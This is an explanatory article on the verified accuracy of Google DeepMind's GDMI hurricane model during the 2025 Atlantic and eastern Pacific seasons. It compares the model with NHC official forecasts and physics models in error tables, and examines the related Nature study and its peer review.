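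Almost half of the deaths were in Haiti, although the eye never crossed it. Camp Perrin, in the south-west, recorded 934 mm of rain, and flooding forced tens of thousands of people from their homes. On 23 October, NHC had predicted catastrophic flash floods in that part of Haiti and urged people to prepare immediately.

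## How accurate the model was in 2025

On 30 March 2026, NHC published its scores for the whole season. Cangialosi and colleagues compared GDMI and other guidance with 240 official forecasts in the Atlantic and 298 in the eastern North Pacific, at eight lead times. GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at most lead times in both oceans. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

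### How NHC scores a forecast

The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. The intensity error is the absolute difference, in knots, between the forecast wind and the best-track wind.

NHC compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, which it calls a homogeneous comparison. Google's researchers followed the same rule in their tests. In the Atlantic, this rule raised the average official five-day track error from 162.0 nautical miles (n mi) over all 64 forecasts to 168.5 n mi over the 59 for which every model in the comparison was available. The five excluded forecasts had an average error of only about 85 n mi. The 6.5 n mi increase from excluding them was larger than the 4.6 n mi difference between GDMI and the official forecast at five days.

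Errors also depend on how hard the season's storms were to predict. To allow for this, NHC calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks is CLIPER5, which had an average error of 293.5 n mi at 72 hours in the Atlantic comparison. GDMI's average error was 66.5 n mi, 77% lower than CLIPER5's, so its skill was 77%. Skill was 72% for the official forecast (81.4 n mi), 65% for the European IFS (102.7 n mi) and 56% for the American GFS (128.6 n mi).

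The baseline for intensity is Decay-SHIFOR5. It predicts a storm's wind speed from the storm's recent behaviour and the behaviour of past storms, then lowers that prediction wherever CLIPER5's predicted track crosses land.

The official three-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 15.8 knots in 2025, 45% above the average for the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 65%, so the official forecast's skill, the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, rose from 43% to 50%.

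### Few storms, but three at Category 5

The Atlantic had 13 named storms and five hurricanes, both slightly below average. Three of the hurricanes (Erin, Humberto and Melissa) reached Category 5, a number exceeded only in 2005, when there were four. For the first time since 1992, no named storm formed between 24 August and 16 September, usually the busiest part of the season, according to Colorado State University's *CSU researchers successfully predict above-normal 2025 Atlantic hurricane season* (2025).

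Atlantic storm tracks were about as hard to predict as usual in 2025. Track errors from CLIPER5, a baseline model, were up to 8% below their five-year average at short lead times and up to 4% above it at four and five days. Intensity was much harder to predict than usual, with baseline errors up to 90% above average, mainly because of rapid intensification. NHC counted 23 episodes, which accounted for about 10% of the season's forecasts.

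Eastern Pacific storms were easier to forecast. Baseline errors were below average at nearly every lead time for both track and intensity, and NHC's official track forecasts set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours.

The baselines' errors are only a rough guide to how hard storms are to forecast, especially at long range. In an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors for one-day forecasts but only 23% for five-day forecasts.

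### Track

The official forecast was a hard standard for a new model to meet. In 2024, the year before GDMI arrived, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time, according to Cangialosi and colleagues.

The table gives average Atlantic track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. TVCA is the plain consensus and HCCA the weighted one.

| Atlantic track | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | TVCA | IFS | GFS ensemble average | GFS | Baseline | Number of forecasts |
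|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 41.0 | 193 |
| 24 h | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 88.8 | 170 |
| 36 h | 34.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 141.5 | 155 |
| 48 h | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 191.0 | 135 |
| 60 h | 50.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 241.9 | 117 |
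| 72 h | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 100.4 | 128.6 | 293.5 | 103 |
| 96 h | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 146.4 | 221.3 | 377.2 | 78 |
| 120 h | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 192.3 | 362.3 | 428.8 | 59 |

GDMI had the smallest track error of any model or consensus for forecasts up to four days ahead. Its error was 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's between 24 and 72 hours. At 12 hours the difference was less than 1 n mi, which means little because the best track is smoothed.

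GDMI had almost no lead at four days, and at five days it was 3% worse than the official forecast and 7% worse than HCCA. The IFS was much less accurate than GDMI at three days but nearly as accurate at five.

NHC's formal target for its average 48-hour track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 52 n mi. The official forecasts missed it, averaging 53.4 n mi over all storms. In the smaller set of cases above, the official forecasts averaged 49.2 n mi and GDMI averaged 41.4 n mi.

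In the eastern Pacific, GDMI's advantage came later and lasted longer. The plain average there is TVCE.

| Eastern Pacific track | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | TVCE | IFS | GFS ensemble average | GFS | Baseline | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 18.3 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 32.4 | 180 |
| 24 h | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 71.6 | 157 |
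| 36 h | 34.5 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 110.0 | 135 |
| 48 h | 38.7 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 149.0 | 116 |
| 60 h | 42.0 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 187.1 | 99 |
| 72 h | 45.3 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 230.9 | 87 |
| 96 h | 56.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 120.5 | 119.0 | 323.2 | 66 |
| 120 h | 87.3 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 136.1 | 165.2 | 159.1 | 403.7 | 49 |

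GDMI, the official forecasts and the consensus aids were about equally accurate up to 36 hours ahead. From 48 hours on, GDMI was more accurate than all the others. It beat the official forecasts, which had just set accuracy records, by 27% at four days and 22% at five.

GDMI's weakest Atlantic result against the official forecast came at five days, a range at which it did very well in the eastern Pacific. Nothing known about the network explains this difference, and a few difficult Atlantic storms could have caused it. In the 2026 figures up to early September, which combine the two oceans, Local 10 put GDMI's lead over the official forecast at as much as 30% at five days.

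### Intensity

The next table gives average Atlantic intensity errors in knots. IVCN is the plain average of intensity models, and HFAI and HFBI are the adjusted forecasts from the two versions of HAFS.

| Atlantic intensity | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | IVCN | HFAI | HFBI | IFS | Baseline | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 195 |
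| 24 h | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 174 |
| 36 h | 11.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 156 |
| 48 h | 12.3 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 137 |
| 60 h | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 119 |
| 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 104 |
| 96 h | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 78 |
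| 120 h | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 59 |

GDMI's intensity error was slightly smaller than the official forecast's at three of the eight lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours), equal at 72 hours, and larger at the other four. Local 10 incorrectly wrote in June 2026 that the model had topped NHC's official intensity forecast "across most forecast periods".

The official forecast had its largest percentage advantage over GDMI at 12 hours. The forecaster has fresh satellite and aircraft measurements of the storm, while GDMI comes from a run that started at least six hours earlier.

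Even matching the official forecast was a strong result for a global model. The IFS, another global model, did worse than the baseline at every lead time up to 60 hours. GDMI also had a smaller error than both versions of HAFS at lead times up to four days.

It did less well in the eastern Pacific:

| Eastern Pacific intensity | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | IVCN | HFAI | HFBI | IFS | Baseline | Number of forecasts |
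|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 180 |
| 24 h | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 157 |
| 36 h | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 135 |
| 48 h | 11.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 116 |
| 60 h | 12.8 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 99 |
| 72 h | 12.9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 87 |
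| 96 h | 15.9 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 66 |
| 120 h | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 49 |

GDMI's error was larger than the official forecast's at every lead time, by between 8% (at 36 hours) and 27% (at 60 hours). GDMI was the best individual model up to 48 hours. After that, at least one version of HAFS was better, and HFAI had a much smaller error at five days. CIRA's *Weekly Report* (2026) describes GDMI's skill here as comparable to that of the simple consensus. That fits the figures up to two days, but IVCN was consistently more accurate at longer lead times.

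NHC has not explained the difference between the oceans. The official forecasts were unusually good in the eastern Pacific, with record accuracy at two and three days, which made them harder for GDMI to beat. The flawed tracker that Google replaced on 25 September may also have affected the eastern Pacific results more, if a larger share of the forecasts there came before the change. NHC did not publish separate scores for the two trackers, or any scores for GDMI's wind radii, which the new tracker improved most.

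### Rapid intensification

An average intensity error mixes ordinary days with the few on which a storm becomes much more dangerous. In their preview of the 2025 results, Cangialosi and colleagues therefore scored Atlantic forecasts of rapid intensification separately, using the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose storms intensify rapidly 20 times, and a model predicts 10 of those cases, misses the other 10 and gives 5 false alarms. Its index is 10 / (10 + 10 + 5), or 0.4. The index leaves out correct forecasts that a storm won't intensify rapidly, because they are easy to make and would far outnumber the other cases.

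The official forecast had the highest index and caught the largest share of the cases. GDMI scored about the same as HWRF, one of the older regional physics models. These results are hard to reconcile with Freedman's CNN report, in which forecasters credited the Google model with letting them reach the "holy grail" of accurately predicting rapid changes in intensity.

GDMI can miss rapid intensification partly because it is an average. Suppose 20 of the 50 ensemble members show a storm strengthening by 40 knots in a day and the other 30 show it strengthening by 10. The average increase is 22 knots, which isn't rapid intensification, so the forecast would count as a miss if the storm did intensify rapidly. A forecaster looking at the individual members would see a 40% chance of rapid intensification.

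Mark DeMaria of CIRA scored those probabilities for both oceans, in a chart that Local 10 published. The underlying measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the storm intensifies rapidly and 0.16 if it does not, and lower is better. Google's ensemble was the best of the systems compared two to three days ahead but struggled at short lead times. (These scores also include forecasts from the old tracker.)

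The ensemble was most useful for early warning, as with Melissa, and least useful in the last day before a storm strengthened. NHC's forecasters, who used the ensemble as one of their sources, had the best record on the yes-or-no question.

### How NHC described the results

In their Atlantic chapter, Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that GDMI "slightly outperformed" NHC from 12 to 72 hours. At 72 hours, GDMI's error was 18% smaller than NHC's. NHC's official errors from 24 to 72 hours were 5 to 9% below their five-year average, so GDMI's lead over NHC was about twice as large as NHC's improvement on that average.

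The word makes more sense in terms of skill, which the chapter was discussing. At 72 hours the official forecast had 72% skill and GDMI had 77%, so their lines are close together on a chart. But because skill was already high, going from 72% to 77% removes nearly a fifth of the remaining error. Cangialosi and colleagues praised GDMI more strongly in the eastern Pacific, writing that it "excelled" there from 48 to 120 hours.

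Wallace Hogsett said in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast." That claim is harder to reconcile with the tables, in which GDMI, an individual model, had smaller track errors than the official forecast at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific.

Hogsett was referring to results over multiple storms and forecasts, and the claim holds over several years. In NHC's Atlantic track comparison for 2023–25, the official forecast was clearly better than the best individual model, the IFS. GDMI was not in that comparison because it had run for only one season. Cangialosi makes a similar point in *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do* with a chart of five-day Atlantic errors since 2001. The best model often changes from one season to the next, but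 NHC is the best guidance for accuracy and consistency together. NHC would have been a good choice for a forecast user who had to pick one source in advance.

The official forecast was at least as accurate as GDMI on intensity, so no model beat it on both track and intensity.

Consistency is harder to judge. NHC's official forecasts have been steadier than the models it tested, but GDMI was not among those models, so NHC has not shown that GDMI was less steady in 2025. Local 10 notes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes in its forecasts. This could explain part of GDMI's lead in track accuracy, though no one has measured how much.

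Hogsett's sentence is still wrong about how accurate the track forecasts were in 2025, though it is reasonable advice to the public about which forecast to follow.

### How far to trust the comparison

The Atlantic five-day result, the least reliable in the tables, comes from 59 forecasts, about 20 of them for Melissa. GDMI's total error was about 270 n mi larger than the official forecast's. If GDMI's error had been 14 n mi smaller in each Melissa forecast, its total would have been smaller than the official forecast's.

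The three-day result is more reliable. 20 forecasts would each have to change by 77 miles to erase GDMI's lead. NHC's tables give no margins of error, but the eastern Pacific's separate set of storms provides a check. GDMI was again more accurate than the official forecast there at two and three days.

GDMI's late start kept the season's first few storms out of both comparisons. NHC excluded those storms for every model, so no model gained an unfair advantage. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that the official forecast compared with the other models in much the same way when they left GDMI out. But the eastern Pacific intensity table omits Hurricane Erick as a result. NHC badly underestimated Erick's rapid intensification before landfall, and the official scores can't show whether GDMI would have done better.

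A more serious concern, which also applies to Google's own tests, is that GDMI is an average but is being compared with single runs of the IFS, the GFS and HAFS. The GFS ensemble average is a fairer comparison for track. Its 72-hour error in the Atlantic was 100.4 n mi, against 128.6 for the single GFS run, so averaging probably helped. GDMI's error was still a third smaller than the ensemble average's. In the eastern Pacific, averaging hardly helped the GFS, and at five days the ensemble average was slightly worse than the single run. Averaging alone therefore can't explain GDMI's results. The tables don't include the average of ECMWF's ensemble, which would have been a harder test.

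The official forecast also depended partly on GDMI. When forecasters moved their track towards GDMI's and GDMI's proved right, they reduced their own error and so narrowed GDMI's lead. The tables therefore probably understate how much better GDMI was than the forecast NHC would have issued without it.

The consensus aids give some idea of how accurate the official forecast would have been without GDMI. According to CIRA, GDMI's results prompted NHC and CIRA to start reworking HCCA and the simple averages to include it, which implies that the 2025 versions did not. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, GDMI's error was 24% smaller than HCCA's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The official forecast's error was 7% smaller than HCCA's, although the two were about equally skilful over 2023–25. Access to GDMI may explain that difference, but some of it could also have come from the forecasters'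 own judgment.

The mix of storms in 2025 may also have widened GDMI's lead. NHC's track errors tend to be smaller for strong storms, and the season had long-lived strong storms and relatively few weak ones. If GDMI's accuracy improves more in such storms than forecasters' does, its lead will shrink in a season of short-lived, disorganised systems. The tables don't separate storms by strength, so they don't show whether GDMI benefits more.

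### The charts published in autumn 2025

Most people first learned of these results from unofficial charts. One, by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared models on the Atlantic season's storms. *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* (Berger, 2025) reported from this chart that Google's model had an average error of 165 nautical miles at five days, compared with 360 for the GFS. NHC's final figures were 173 and 362.

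Preliminary charts rely partly on positions that forecasters estimated in real time, because NHC finishes its best tracks later. This usually makes little difference to a season's averages, according to the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*. The choice of models mattered more. McNoldy left out the IFS because its forecasts were not yet publicly available. TechSpot thought the IFS was unlikely to have beaten Google's model, and the final figures confirmed this, but the two models' five-day track errors in the Atlantic differed by less than 2 n mi.

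Comparing GDMI with the GFS alone greatly exaggerated the gap between AI and physics-based models. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here’s What That Means* concluded from the charts that it might be time to start phasing out physics-based models. The IFS's five-day result is a strong argument against that, and Google's model also depends on ECMWF's physics-based analysis for its starting conditions.

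Local 10 reported in November, based on James Franklin's charts combining the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, that Google's model had been the top performer for both track and intensity in both oceans. Franklin told Michigan Public that "It was the best guidance we saw this year". For track, the final figures support this. Weighting each ocean's five-day average by its number of forecasts gives a combined error of 134 n mi for GDMI, 143 for the official forecast and 144 for HCCA. GDMI has the lowest combined error at every lead time because its advantage in the eastern Pacific outweighs its small deficit in the Atlantic.

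With the same weighting, the combined intensity error at 72 hours was 13.8 knots for GDMI, 12.7 for the official forecast and 15.0 for HFBI. GDMI was the best individual model in the Atlantic, but HFBI was more accurate in the eastern Pacific, a difference the combined chart does not show.

### Why the GFS did so badly

McNoldy found that the GFS's five-day Atlantic track error was its highest in 20 years. Melissa was part of the reason. The GFS kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and its five-day forecasts missed by an average of about 500 miles (roughly 430 n mi).

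NOAA's modelling centre later calculated the season's errors with and without Melissa, in a chart that Local 10 published. The storm raised the GFS's average Atlantic track error by roughly 20 to 30% at lead times of four to seven days. Removing a 30% increase from NHC's five-day figure for the GFS still leaves about 280 n mi. That is far above the errors of GDMI and the IFS with Melissa included, so the GFS must have had trouble with other storms too.

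Some people blamed the GFS's poor Atlantic forecasts on government cuts that had reduced weather data collection. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, objected that missing data should have harmed other global models too. NHC's tables support his objection. The GFS ensemble starts from largely the same observations as the single GFS run, but its average five-day error in the Atlantic was 192 n mi, compared with 362 n mi for the single run. In the eastern Pacific, the GFS's performance was ordinary. A general data shortage would not easily explain a failure confined to one ocean and mostly to one version of the model. The tables don't identify the real cause, which Lowry expected the modelling centre to need time to find.

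Lowry also pointed out that when the GFS has a bad year, the official forecast is usually worse too. But in 2025 the official Atlantic track errors were below their five-year average at every lead time. Lowry attributes this to forecasters seeing early how badly the GFS was doing, giving it less weight, and having GDMI to counteract it.

The GFS may still have had some influence on the official forecasts. At five days, the official Atlantic positions were on average 120 n mi east-north-east of the storms, compared with an average displacement of 11 n mi over the previous five years. The GFS erred in the same general direction with Melissa by turning it out to sea too soon. But ECMWF's models also turned Melissa too early, so the GFS was not the only possible source of the bias.

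### Other AI models

GDMI is the only AI weather model in NHC's four tables. *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, by Hogsett and Santos, lists two others that forecasters could use in 2025: ECMWF's AIFS and NOAA's AI ensemble, AI-GEFS. Forecasters received AIFS output as weather maps, while GDMI and AI-GEFS were in the database that holds NHC's storm forecasts. Hogsett and Santos show promising AI-GEFS tracks from the first 18 forecast cycles of Hurricane Erin but give no error figures for the season.

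The evidence on AIFS is better. Franklin and DeMaria's chart of 2025 results for the Atlantic and Pacific shows that both AIFS and GDMI had smaller track errors than the official forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* also rates AIFS as substantially better than the IFS on cyclone tracks. Two AI models from different developers did better than NHC's forecasters on track in the same year, which makes it less likely that either was just lucky.

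ECMWF's AIFS showed no skill over the baseline in the same researchers' intensity chart because it made storms much too weak. Cangialosi's slides describe both the Google and ECMWF models as "Good for track and intensity", but in 2025 that was true only of Google's model.

In August 2026, Maier-Gerber and colleagues published a correction that adjusts AIFS's intensity forecasts after the model has run. Applied to the 2025 storms, it cut the intensity error to a third, according to Local 10. AIFS's weather maps must already have contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength. The correction came too late to be used in 2025, and so far it works only on the single AIFS forecast, not the ensemble.

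## What the 2025 season contributed to the Nature study

The *Nature* study of the model, published in August 2026, draws most of its evidence from the storms of 2023 and 2024. The 2025 season adds a further test, on forecasts that the model issued before anyone knew what the storms would do. Readers can easily mistake the study for a report on the 2025 season, because Google DeepMind's announcement describes Hurricane Melissa before it mentions which storms the researchers used for testing.

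### Which evidence comes from which year

| Test | Period | Area | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cyclone comparisons | 2023–24 | All oceans, but only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific for regional models | Errors in track, intensity and size |
| Cyclone probabilities | 2023–24 | All oceans | How useful and reliable the stated chances are |
| Global weather | 2023 | Whole globe | Wind, temperature, pressure and humidity |
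| Live season | 2025 | Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Errors of the ensemble average |

For each year's cyclone tests, Alet and colleagues used a version of the model trained only on earlier years. They also compared the model's global weather forecasts with those of ECMWF's ensemble, ENS. Google's model scored better on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by an average of 10.8%.

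The 2025 results were a late addition. According to the researchers' replies in the *Peer Review File*, no referee had asked for them, but the journal's editor had stressed the model's use in live forecasting. The best-track archive was still provisional for 2025, and outside the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, which NHC covers, it did not yet have final classifications of which systems counted as tropical storms. The researchers therefore tested the model only in those two basins and left out the probabilities. They put the results in an appendix and let the editor decide whether the abstract should refer to 2023–24 or 2023–25.

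Google published its forecasts for the 2025 season as it made them, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the outcomes. Tests on past storms can't fully rule that out, because developers already know what the storms did, and that knowledge can influence their choices even if they keep the test years out of the training data.

### Three versions of the 2025 forecasts

Because Google replaced the model's tracker on 25 September 2025, Alet and colleagues scored three versions of the season's forecasts, all from the same network:

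- The original tracker, applied to the whole season.
- The improved tracker, applied to the whole season.
- The forecasts issued in real time, which used the original tracker until 25 September and the improved one afterwards.

The improvement was in intensity and, above all, wind radii, since the two trackers gave similar paths.

Only the real-time version measures how the model performed for forecasters. The developers released the improved tracker after many of the season's storms had ended, so rerunning the whole season with it gives them some benefit of hindsight. However, they are unlikely to have fitted the change to particular storms, because it was a general correction to how the tracker processes the maps.

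The main 2023–24 results also use the improved tracker, so their intensity and size figures are for a better system than forecasters had during the first fifteen weeks of live forecasts. The track results are less affected.

The original tracker accounts for less of the Atlantic real-time record than the date of the change suggests. Cangialosi and colleagues found that about 70% of the season's activity, measured by the strength and duration of its storms, came after 10 September. Humberto's rapid strengthening and all of Melissa came after the change.

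A chart in Google DeepMind's announcement shows that the model's three-day errors for 2023 to 2025 were around 100 km for track and 11 knots for intensity. In NHC's figures for the live 2025 forecasts, the errors averaged about 105 km and 13.8 knots across both oceans. The track figures agree well, while the intensity figures differ more. However, the two sources may cover different storms and versions of the tracker, and intensity was unusually hard to forecast for the Atlantic storms of 2025.

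### What "a day of lead time" means

Google DeepMind says the model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy, so that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Such a gain is the difference between the lead times at which the model and another forecast have the same error.

NHC's 2025 Atlantic figures allow a check on live forecasts. GDMI had an average track error of 66.5 nautical miles (n mi) at 72 hours. The IFS had an error of 65.2 n mi at 48 hours and 83.6 at 60 hours. If its error grew steadily between those times, it reached 66.5 n mi at:

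48 + 12 × (66.5 − 65.2) / (83.6 − 65.2) ≈ 49 hours

GDMI therefore gained about 23 hours on the IFS, almost exactly the day that Google DeepMind describes. NHC's official forecast had an error of 62.2 n mi at 60 hours and 81.4 n mi at 72 hours, so it reached 66.5 n mi at about 63 hours, and GDMI's gain over it was only about 9 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for other lead times and for the eastern Pacific. A negative number means that GDMI was behind.

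| GDMI's lead time | Atlantic: gain on the IFS (hours) | Atlantic: gain on the official forecast (hours) | Eastern Pacific: gain on the IFS (hours) | Eastern Pacific: gain on the official forecast (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 h | 21 | 13 | 21 | 5 |
| 72 h | 23 | 9 | 38 | 15 |
| 96 h | 15 | 2 | 43 | 20 |
| 120 h | 1 | −2 | 34 | 17 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's extra day of lead time over the IFS had disappeared by the fifth day of the forecast, while in the eastern Pacific its advantage was well over a day from the third day onwards. Part of the difference comes from the method, which counts the hours between GDMI's lead time and the shorter lead time at which the IFS had the same error. At 72 hours, GDMI's error was 36 n mi smaller than the IFS's in the Atlantic and 26 n mi smaller in the eastern Pacific. The smaller improvement counts as more hours because errors grew more slowly with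 lead time in the eastern Pacific.

The study compares the model's tracks with those from ENS, not the single IFS forecast. In the 2023–24 tests, the ENS average had a smaller track error than the single forecast only from three and a half days onwards. The IFS is therefore a reasonable substitute for ENS at 72 hours, but it is probably easier to beat than ENS at four and five days.

For storms from all oceans in 2023 and 2024, Alet and colleagues found that the model gained 27 hours of lead time over ENS at an error of 300 km (162 n mi). ECMWF's own progress with ENS between 2005–14 and 2015–24 was about 22 hours at the same error. Google DeepMind bases its claim that the model is worth a decade of progress on this comparison.

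In the 2025 Atlantic figures, GDMI and the IFS reached an error of 162 n mi, the level the researchers chose, shortly before the fifth day, with GDMI only about 2 hours ahead. The live season therefore supports the claim of a one-day advantage for forecasts three days ahead, but the Atlantic results don't support it at the researchers' chosen error. The Atlantic sample is much smaller than theirs, and Melissa accounts for about a third of its five-day forecasts.

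For intensity, the researchers compared their model with HWRF, an older American regional model with a long record. Between 2009–14 and 2019–24, the lead time at which HWRF's error reached 15 knots grew by about 31 hours. Google's model extended it by another 40 hours in the 2023–24 tests. In NHC's 2025 tables, its advantage over HWRF was about 45 hours in the Atlantic but only about 7 in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, its advantage was about 31 hours over HAFS, HWRF's successor, and it had none over the official forecast.

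Google DeepMind also says in its announcement that the forecasts "can give an extra day of warning". The calculation doesn't show that, because it compares models with one another, whereas NHC bases its warnings on the official forecast, which already draws on many models. A more accurate track forecast may help NHC choose the right stretch of coast, but NHC would still issue its hurricane warnings 36 hours ahead.

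### The timing advantage given to ENS

In their main comparisons, Alet and colleagues assumed that ENS reaches forecasters 6 hours sooner than it usually does. The 27-hour gain excludes such delays because it counts lead time from the start of each model's run.

A forecaster would also benefit from having a newer Google run, which would raise the practical gain to roughly 33 hours. Leaving out the delays therefore makes the researchers' result more conservative. It also makes the comparison of the two models cleaner, because it excludes the benefit of Google's forecasts arriving sooner.

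### Storms that a model misses

Like NHC, the researchers counted a forecast in the main comparisons only if every model predicted that the storm would still exist. The comparisons therefore leave out some important mistakes, such as when a model wrongly predicted that the storm would have ended.

If one model wrongly predicts that a storm will die out on the third day, the comparison excludes every model's forecasts of that storm for later days. If a model predicts a storm that never forms, as Google's model did just before Hurricane Erin, there is no real position to compare with the forecast.

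One referee warned that this scoring could strongly favour a model that misses many storms but forecasts the few it predicts very well. The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms that it predicts. The researchers declined, partly because HAFS doesn't run for every storm and a missing run would look like a miss. They pointed instead to their probability tests, which include every storm and penalise both misses and false alarms.

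Those tests use relative economic value, which measures how much money a forecast saves someone who has to decide whether to take precautions:

value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

Suppose dangerous winds hit a port on 10 days out of 1,000. Precautions cost $1 million a day, and an unprotected hit costs $50 million. Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is to never take precautions, and the hits cost $500 million. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to $10 million.

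A cautious model warns the port on 4 days and is right each time. The port pays $4 million for precautions and $300 million for the six hits the model missed, so the forecast has a value of 40%. A bolder model warns on 28 days and predicts eight of the ten hits. The port pays $28 million for precautions and $100 million for the other two hits, which gives a value of 76%. The cautious model could have the smaller track error on the storms that both models predicted.

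This answers the referee well for 2023 and 2024, when Google's model had a higher value than ENS at many lead times. It doesn't cover 2025, because the study's live test includes only the errors of the average forecast, not how often the live forecasts missed storms or raised false alarms.

The values are also somewhat optimistic for every model, because the researchers tried every possible probability at which a user might take precautions and reported the best result. A port has to choose that probability before the season.

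A referee also asked for a separate test of how well the model predicts storm formation. The researchers expected the model to do much better than ENS, but chose not to test this. They argued that the exact time and place of formation are particularly uncertain in the records, and that the probability tests already reward a model for predicting new storms. However, those tests don't score new storms separately from existing ones.

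### Averages, single forecasts and storm size

The referee who thought it unfair to compare Google's ensemble average with single HAFS forecasts suggested adding individual ensemble members. The researchers replied that their supplementary material showed both. But the published supplement's comparisons with regional models include only the ensemble average, so it is unclear how a single Google forecast would do against a single HAFS forecast.

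The results for storm size depend on whether the researchers counted storms too weak to have a given wind radius as zeros or left them out. For example, a storm with a maximum wind of 50 knots has no hurricane-force winds, so its radius for 64-knot winds is zero. Including these zeros adds many easy cases and lowers the average error.

The choice also changes the sample size. In charts that the researchers sent to the referees, the stricter method left 247 one-day forecasts of the 64-knot radius and 65 five-day forecasts. Including the zeros raised those numbers to 743 and 226. The researchers reported that their model stayed ahead under either method, except at one lead time.

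The researchers also tested forecasts of the distance from a cyclone's centre to its strongest winds, which affects how high the sea rises at the coast. The model beat both HAFS and ENS, but the researchers left this result out of the paper because records of the distance are sparse and less reliable.

### How far ahead the evidence goes

The model makes forecasts for up to 15 days, and one referee noted that the draft's abstract claimed this range while the text offered little evidence beyond five days. The researchers answered that each test runs as far as the data allow:

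- Comparisons with HAFS stop at about five days, because HAFS forecasts end soon after that.
- Comparisons of individual storms with ENS stop at about seven days, because few storms last longer.
- Tests of cyclone probabilities stop at ten days, when ENS's storm tracks end.
- Only the global weather tests cover all 15 days.

The results for six and seven days aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the chart that includes the zeros, the number of forecasts falls from 743 at one day to 226 at five days, then rises to 315 at six because HAFS is no longer in the comparison and storms it didn't forecast can count again. A change in the model's average error between days five and six may therefore come from the change in which storms are counted.

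The study doesn't show that the model can predict a particular storm's path two weeks ahead, and NHC's 2025 scores only cover forecasts up to five days ahead. A good 15-day weather forecast should still help with forecasting cyclones.

### The "solved problem" objection

The referee who asked about hit rates was enthusiastic about the model but worried about the paper's effect on other research. The draft contained little about the model's limitations. The referee thought this was dangerous while some public weather services were losing funding, because readers might conclude that AI had solved cyclone forecasting. The referee suggested discussing rainfall, the poorer storm records outside American waters, and the model's dependence on ECMWF's analysis of the current weather.

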